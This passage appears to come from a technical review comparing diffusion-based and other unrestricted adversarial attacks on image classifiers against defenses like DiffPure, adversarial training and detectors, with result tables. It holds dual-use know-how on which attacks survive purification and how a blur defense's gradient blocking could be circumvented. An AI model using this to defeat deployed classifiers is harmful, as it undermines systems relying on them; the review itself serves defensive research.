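| Attack | Accuracy without DiffPure | Accuracy with DiffPure | Share of the loss restored |
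|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 13.9% | 27.8% | 21% |
| Natural Color Fool | 17.4% | 32.2% | 23% |
| PI-FGSM | 0% | 21.5% | 27% |
| MI-FGSM | 0% | 38.4% | 48% |
| S²I-FGSM | 0% | 47.0% | 58% |
| TI-FGSM | 0.1% | 55.6% | 69% |

DiffPure raised the classifier's accuracy by 13.9 points against DiffAttack, 14.8 against Natural Color Fool and 38.4 against MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that purification affects DiffAttack least. But accuracy after purification is still lowest against PI-FGSM, because it was zero before purification.

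Natural Color Fool and PI-FGSM survive almost as well as DiffAttack, although neither passes an image through a denoiser. Natural Color Fool recolors whole regions and PI-FGSM spreads its noise over patches, so both fit the explanation based on coarse changes. TI-FGSM fits less well. It blurs its gradients, but DiffPure still undoes most of its effect, perhaps because its changes are too weak to survive.

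The DiffAttack paper also tested NRP, a purifier from 2020. NRP raised accuracy on DiffAttack images by only 2.3 percentage points, to 16.2%, but accuracy on purified S²I-FGSM images was even lower, at 3.2%.

### ACA and APA under DiffPure

Chen and colleagues, the ACA team, made adversarial images with the transformer ViT-B and tested them on a different classifier, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 with DiffPure in front of it. The classifier misclassified 63.7% of the ACA images, compared with 15.4% of clean photographs.

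The same classifier did better without DiffPure, with error rates of 59.8% on ACA's images and 6.8% on clean ones. DiffPure thus made the classifier get about 9% of the clean photographs wrong that it would otherwise have gotten right. If DiffPure caused errors on the same share of attacked images and corrected none, the error rates would be those in the third column below. The APA and DiffPGD-MI results come from Jiang and colleagues, whose figures for the older attacks match those in the ACA paper exactly.

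| Images | Error without DiffPure | Error expected if DiffPure corrects nothing | Error with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4% | 34.1% | 39.6% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 32.1% | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 63.5% | 63.7% |
| APA, skip gradient | 66.8% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| APA, true gradient | 72.5% | 75.0% | 71.2% |

On balance, DiffPure did not reduce the errors caused by ACA, though it corrected a few of those caused by APA. It made the recolored images worse than expected, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' warning about color.

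DiffPGD-MI's images have also been through a diffusion model, but DiffPure still brought the attack's error rate down to 12 points above the clean rate, so one earlier pass through a diffusion model is evidently not enough to protect an attack from purification.

### IDATA and the 2026 comparison

*IDATA* uses the network Mixer-B as both surrogate and target. Its comparison also includes a guided purifier, which starts from random noise and uses the suspicious image only to steer the denoising. The table gives attack success, so higher numbers mean more of the attack survived.

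| Attack | No purifier | DiffPure | Guided purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9% | 86.5% | 78.8% |
| ACA | 92.5% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| DiffAttack | 83.1% | 69.2% | 56.6% |
| PI-FGSM | 100% | 58.5% | 44.5% |
| DI-FGSM | 100% | 47.6% | 40.5% |

DiffPure cut IDATA's success by 6.8 points and DiffAttack's by 13.9. The DiffAttack figure equals that team's own 2023 result to the decimal, although the team attacked Inception-v3. DI-FGSM's drop of 52.4 points also matches its 2023 result. Two such coincidences are unlikely, so these numbers may have been carried over from the older paper instead of measured again. IDATA's lead under the guided purifier doesn't have this problem and is larger, with a drop of 8.0 points against 26.5 for DiffAttack.

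ACA lost 15.8 points in the *IDATA* test, while DiffPure corrected none of the errors ACA caused in the ACA paper's test. The two results are compatible. The *IDATA* test classifies images with the network they were made to fool, and some of the errors probably depend on details that affect only that network. Purification can remove those details. In the ACA paper's test, the images had to fool a different classifier, so most of these errors were already absent before purification.

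The DiffAttack, ACA, APA and IDATA papers each report one DiffPure result per attack, without comparing noise levels. Nie and colleagues found that the best noise level $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.075 for one kind of pixel attack to 0.15 for an attack that warps the image, since stronger changes need more noise. A purifier tuned to the diffusion attacks might therefore work better against them, but with somewhat lower accuracy on clean images.

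### Newer purifiers

The tests above also leave out the hardest case for the defender, an attacker who knows about the purifier and attacks it directly. Even pixel attacks of this kind have lowered DiffPure's accuracy. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.0% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under an attack that averages gradients over repeated runs of the random purifier.

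Two members of that team had earlier built AdvDiff, and they designed their new defense with unrestricted attacks in mind. It first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbors, leaving out the pixel itself. A super-resolution diffusion model then generates a sharp picture from random noise, guided by the blurred image. The blur removes fine detail that an attacker may have planted, and the new detail comes from a model trained on clean images. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that blurring alone may not work on unrestricted examples, which don't consist of a photograph plus a perturbation.

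Against AdvDiff on CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 21.6% with DiffPure, between 23% and 27% with three other diffusion purifiers, and 34.0% with the new method, or 37.7% after fine-tuning. Even with the new method, the classifier gets more than 60% of the images wrong, though some of those errors may come from images that don't show the intended class. The team also ran DiffAttack on ImageNet, and reports that the new method outperforms earlier purifiers against unrestricted attacks generally.

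Its results against attackers who know the defense are less convincing. The team's implementation of the blur blocks gradients, so they computed gradients only through the diffusion model. But a blur is a weighted average, so an attacker could easily write a version that lets gradients through.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds strong noise to the pixels that the classifier focuses on and weak noise elsewhere. This preserves more of the image, but it may work poorly against DiffAttack, which seems to rely partly on changes to the background.

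### Older defended classifiers

The DiffAttack paper covers eight other defenses, again with Inception-v3 as surrogate. HGD is a trained denoiser, and R&P randomly resizes and pads the image. NIPS-r3 placed third in the 2017 competition that supplied the test photographs. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The last four are adversarially trained Inception-type networks. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images. The paper doesn't report accuracy without an attack for these defenses, but the PerC-AL column is a rough guide to it because PerC-AL barely fools any unseen classifier.

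| Defense | PerC-AL | DiffAttack | Strongest other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 95.6% | 62.0% | 71.1% (Natural Color Fool) |
| R&P | 94.4% | 65.5% | 66.4% (Natural Color Fool) |
| NIPS-r3 | 96.7% | 70.0% | 57.2% (PI-FGSM) |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.2% | 52.8% | 29.0% (Natural Color Fool) |
| Adv-Inc-v3 | 80.8% | 46.0% | 42.3% (PI-FGSM) |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 76.7% | 43.8% | 45.0% (PI-FGSM) |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 75.4% | 43.1% | 44.6% (PI-FGSM) |
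| IncRes-v2ens | 88.6% | 58.3% | 60.5% (Natural Color Fool) |

DiffAttack clearly leads only against HGD. Its other leads are about two points or less, and it loses by 24 points against randomized smoothing, 13 against NIPS-r3 and 4 against Adv-Inc-v3. The attacks that beat it are again the two that make coarse changes without a diffusion model.

Adversarial training gave these networks little protection. Their accuracy was 30 to 35 points lower under DiffAttack than under PerC-AL, compared with a gap of about 25 points for the ten undefended classifiers. The gap may be larger for the adversarially trained networks because most of them share the surrogate's architecture.

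The defenses made almost no difference to ACA, whose success averaged 58.1% over eleven defenses, including two networks trained to rely less on texture, and 58.7% over nine undefended classifiers. In the *IDATA* comparison, with images made on Mixer-B, IDATA averaged 62.8% success on the same four adversarially trained networks, ACA 61.0%, DiffAttack 47.5% and PI-FGSM 21.0%. *IDATA* says that its attack beats the others in all defense settings, but ACA was slightly ahead on IncRes-v2ens, and the gap between their averages is within sampling error.

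The adversarially trained Inception networks date from about 2018, and their training covered small pixel changes, not changes in content such as a new sky or a reshaped strawberry. Nie and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10 that show how narrow such protection can be. A classifier trained against $L_\infty$ attacks was 49.0% accurate under that kind of attack but 4.8% accurate under one that warps the image. A classifier trained on warped images was 53.9% accurate under warping and 0.1% accurate under the $L_\infty$ attack. Fooling the Inception networks is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training fails in general.

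### One newer robust classifier

Jiang and colleagues included a more recent target, the vision transformer ViT-B-CvSt, from a 2023 study of adversarial training on ImageNet. The table compares its error rate with the average for three of the older Inception networks. All the attacks used an ordinary ViT-B as the surrogate.

| Images | Three older Inception networks | ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.1% | 8.4% |
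| Natural Color Fool | 27.0% | 35.8% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 31.0% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| APA, skip gradient | 65.8% | 45.6% |
| APA, true gradient | 72.5% | 42.1% |

The stronger version of APA, which did best on the older networks, loses 30 points and falls behind ACA, which loses only 7. Natural Color Fool does better than before. APA's drop is an exception to Jiang and colleagues' claim that existing defenses "remain ineffective against unrestricted adversarial attacks". The newer training seems to help against changes that stay fairly close to the photograph but to do little against heavy ones. ACA's images are also the most likely to have lost their original class, so some of the 51.1% may not be the classifier's mistakes.

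This is only one classifier, and every diffusion attack that optimizes a latent still raises its error rate to at least five times the clean rate. Robust training has continued to improve on its usual benchmarks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds features from a diffusion model to training that already uses diffusion-generated images, and raises accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 67.3% to 67.9%. AutoAttack keeps its changes within a pixel bound, so the gain may not carry over to attacks that optimize inverted latents. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no figures for DiffAttack, ACA or IDATA on classifiers trained this way.

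It turned up none for current vision-language models either, though research on attacking them with diffusion is active. Alotaibi and Ahmed catalog ten papers on these attacks, and Jiang and colleagues extended APA to visual question answering.

### Training on the attack's own images

The most direct defense would be to train a classifier on images from these attacks. Chen and colleagues proposed this as future work in the DiffAttack paper, hoping it might improve robustness without the usual loss of accuracy on clean photographs. No published trial of the idea was found.

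Adversarial training on these images is difficult partly because they take so long to make. At 30 seconds per image, one RTX 3090 would need about 417 days to make a single DiffAttack version of each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, and adversarial training normally involves making new attacks as the classifier changes. The training can also teach the classifier something false if, for example, an attack has turned a husky into a wolf but the picture is still labeled as a husky.

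### Detecting the images

A defender might instead reject suspicious images without trying to classify them. The defender could start with detectors of AI-generated images, since a diffusion model's decoder produces every image in these attacks. One detector, DIRE, inverts an image, regenerates it and measures the difference. Diffusion models tend to reproduce their own output more closely than real photographs, so a small difference is evidence that the image was generated. A detector like this would also flag harmless images edited with Stable Diffusion.

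Researchers disagree about how well reconstruction resists attacks. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) finds that reconstruction makes detectors more robust, especially on kinds of images missing from their training data. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) finds that reconstruction-based detectors are highly vulnerable to small pixel changes when the attacker knows both the detector and its diffusion model. Both papers are about hiding the origin of a generated picture, which is a different task from detecting that DiffAttack has altered a real photograph.

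The *SCOOTER* study, which used human raters, is the closest thing to a detection test. I found no error rates for an automatic detector trained to find images from these attacks.
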